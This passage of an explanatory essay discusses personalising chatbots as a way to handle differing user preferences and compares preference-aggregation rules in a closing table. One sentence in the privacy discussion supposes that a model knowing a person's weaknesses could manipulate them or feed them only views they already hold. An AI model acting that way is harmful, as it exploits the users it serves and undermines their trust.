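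Gârbacea calls this "a genuine Pareto improvement", because people with unusual preferences gain and nobody else loses. In the car example, a chatbot that gives everyone the full page could switch to giving Ana two lines. Ana gains, Ben and Chloe still get their page, and the developer doesn't have to compare anyone's gains. Proportional methods don't achieve this, because they give Ana a two-line answer only some of the time and sometimes give one to Ben.

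A developer can personalise a model by including a user's past messages or stated wishes in the prompt, training a small set of extra parameters for each user, or sending users to different specialised parts of one model. Gârbacea reports that personalised models do 15 to 30 percent better than ordinary ones on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text generation, and that one system can serve thousands of these small sets of extra parameters from a single graphics processor.

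Park and colleagues' shared features reduce the amount of data needed. If a developer wants rewards for 1,000 people and the embedding has 1,000 features, learning each person's weights separately means estimating a million numbers. If ten shared features are enough, the developer estimates 10,000 numbers to define them and another 10,000 for everyone's weights. Each new user adds only ten more. For developers who can't maintain a separate model for each person, Park and colleagues also propose grouping similar users and training one model per group. With fewer groups, each model has more data but fits each person less well.

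Personalisation may still leave some users worse off. If the system wrongly guesses a user's preferences from a few messages, it may give worse answers to someone whom the average model served well. It also requires detailed information about people. Gârbacea accepts that this threatens privacy, and that a model which knows someone's weaknesses could manipulate them or show them only views they already hold.

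Personalisation also can't settle conflicts over something that affects several people. In the earlier example of the landlord's letter, adapting the chatbot to the landlord makes the letter more forceful, which is what the tenant objects to. Policies x, y and z can't be personalised either if whichever one the chatbot follows affects both groups, and neither can a statement written on behalf of a whole group.

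Gârbacea similarly argues that a chatbot can freely adapt its style, tone, length and technical level, because these mainly affect the user. Sensitive and value-laden topics need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has learned about them. Rules on accuracy, safety and harm to other people must be the same for everyone, whatever a user prefers. Gârbacea suggests setting those rules through open deliberation that people can challenge, but doesn't say how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Someone also has to decide which effects on others count, as in the dispute between Prude and Lewd.

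The table compares the main rules when information about preferences is accurate and there is no penalty for drifting. The Pareto condition here applies to single responses or policies. A random rule meets it if it never produces a response that everyone likes less than another available one.

| Rule | Information used | Pareto condition | Comparison assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | Everyone's utilities | Met | Units |
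| Maximin | Everyone's utilities | Met | Levels |
| Product of utilities | Everyone's utilities, measured from an agreed zero | Met if all values are positive | Equal proportional changes count equally |
| Sum after rescaling | Everyone's utilities, each on a private scale | Met | A convention, such as equal ranges |
| Park and colleagues' family, with α not zero | Everyone's rewards | Met for finite α, but mixtures can violate shared preferences | Levels and units |
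| Nash learning (maximal lotteries) | Share of raters preferring each response to each other | Met | None, but every vote counts equally |
| Random dictatorship | First choices | Met, but mixtures can violate shared preferences | None, but everyone has an equal chance to decide |
| Kim and colleagues' method | Share of raters preferring each response to each other | Met | None, but shares of probability follow numbers of people |
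| Personalisation | Each user's own preferences | Met for each user's own answers | None, if answers affect only the user |
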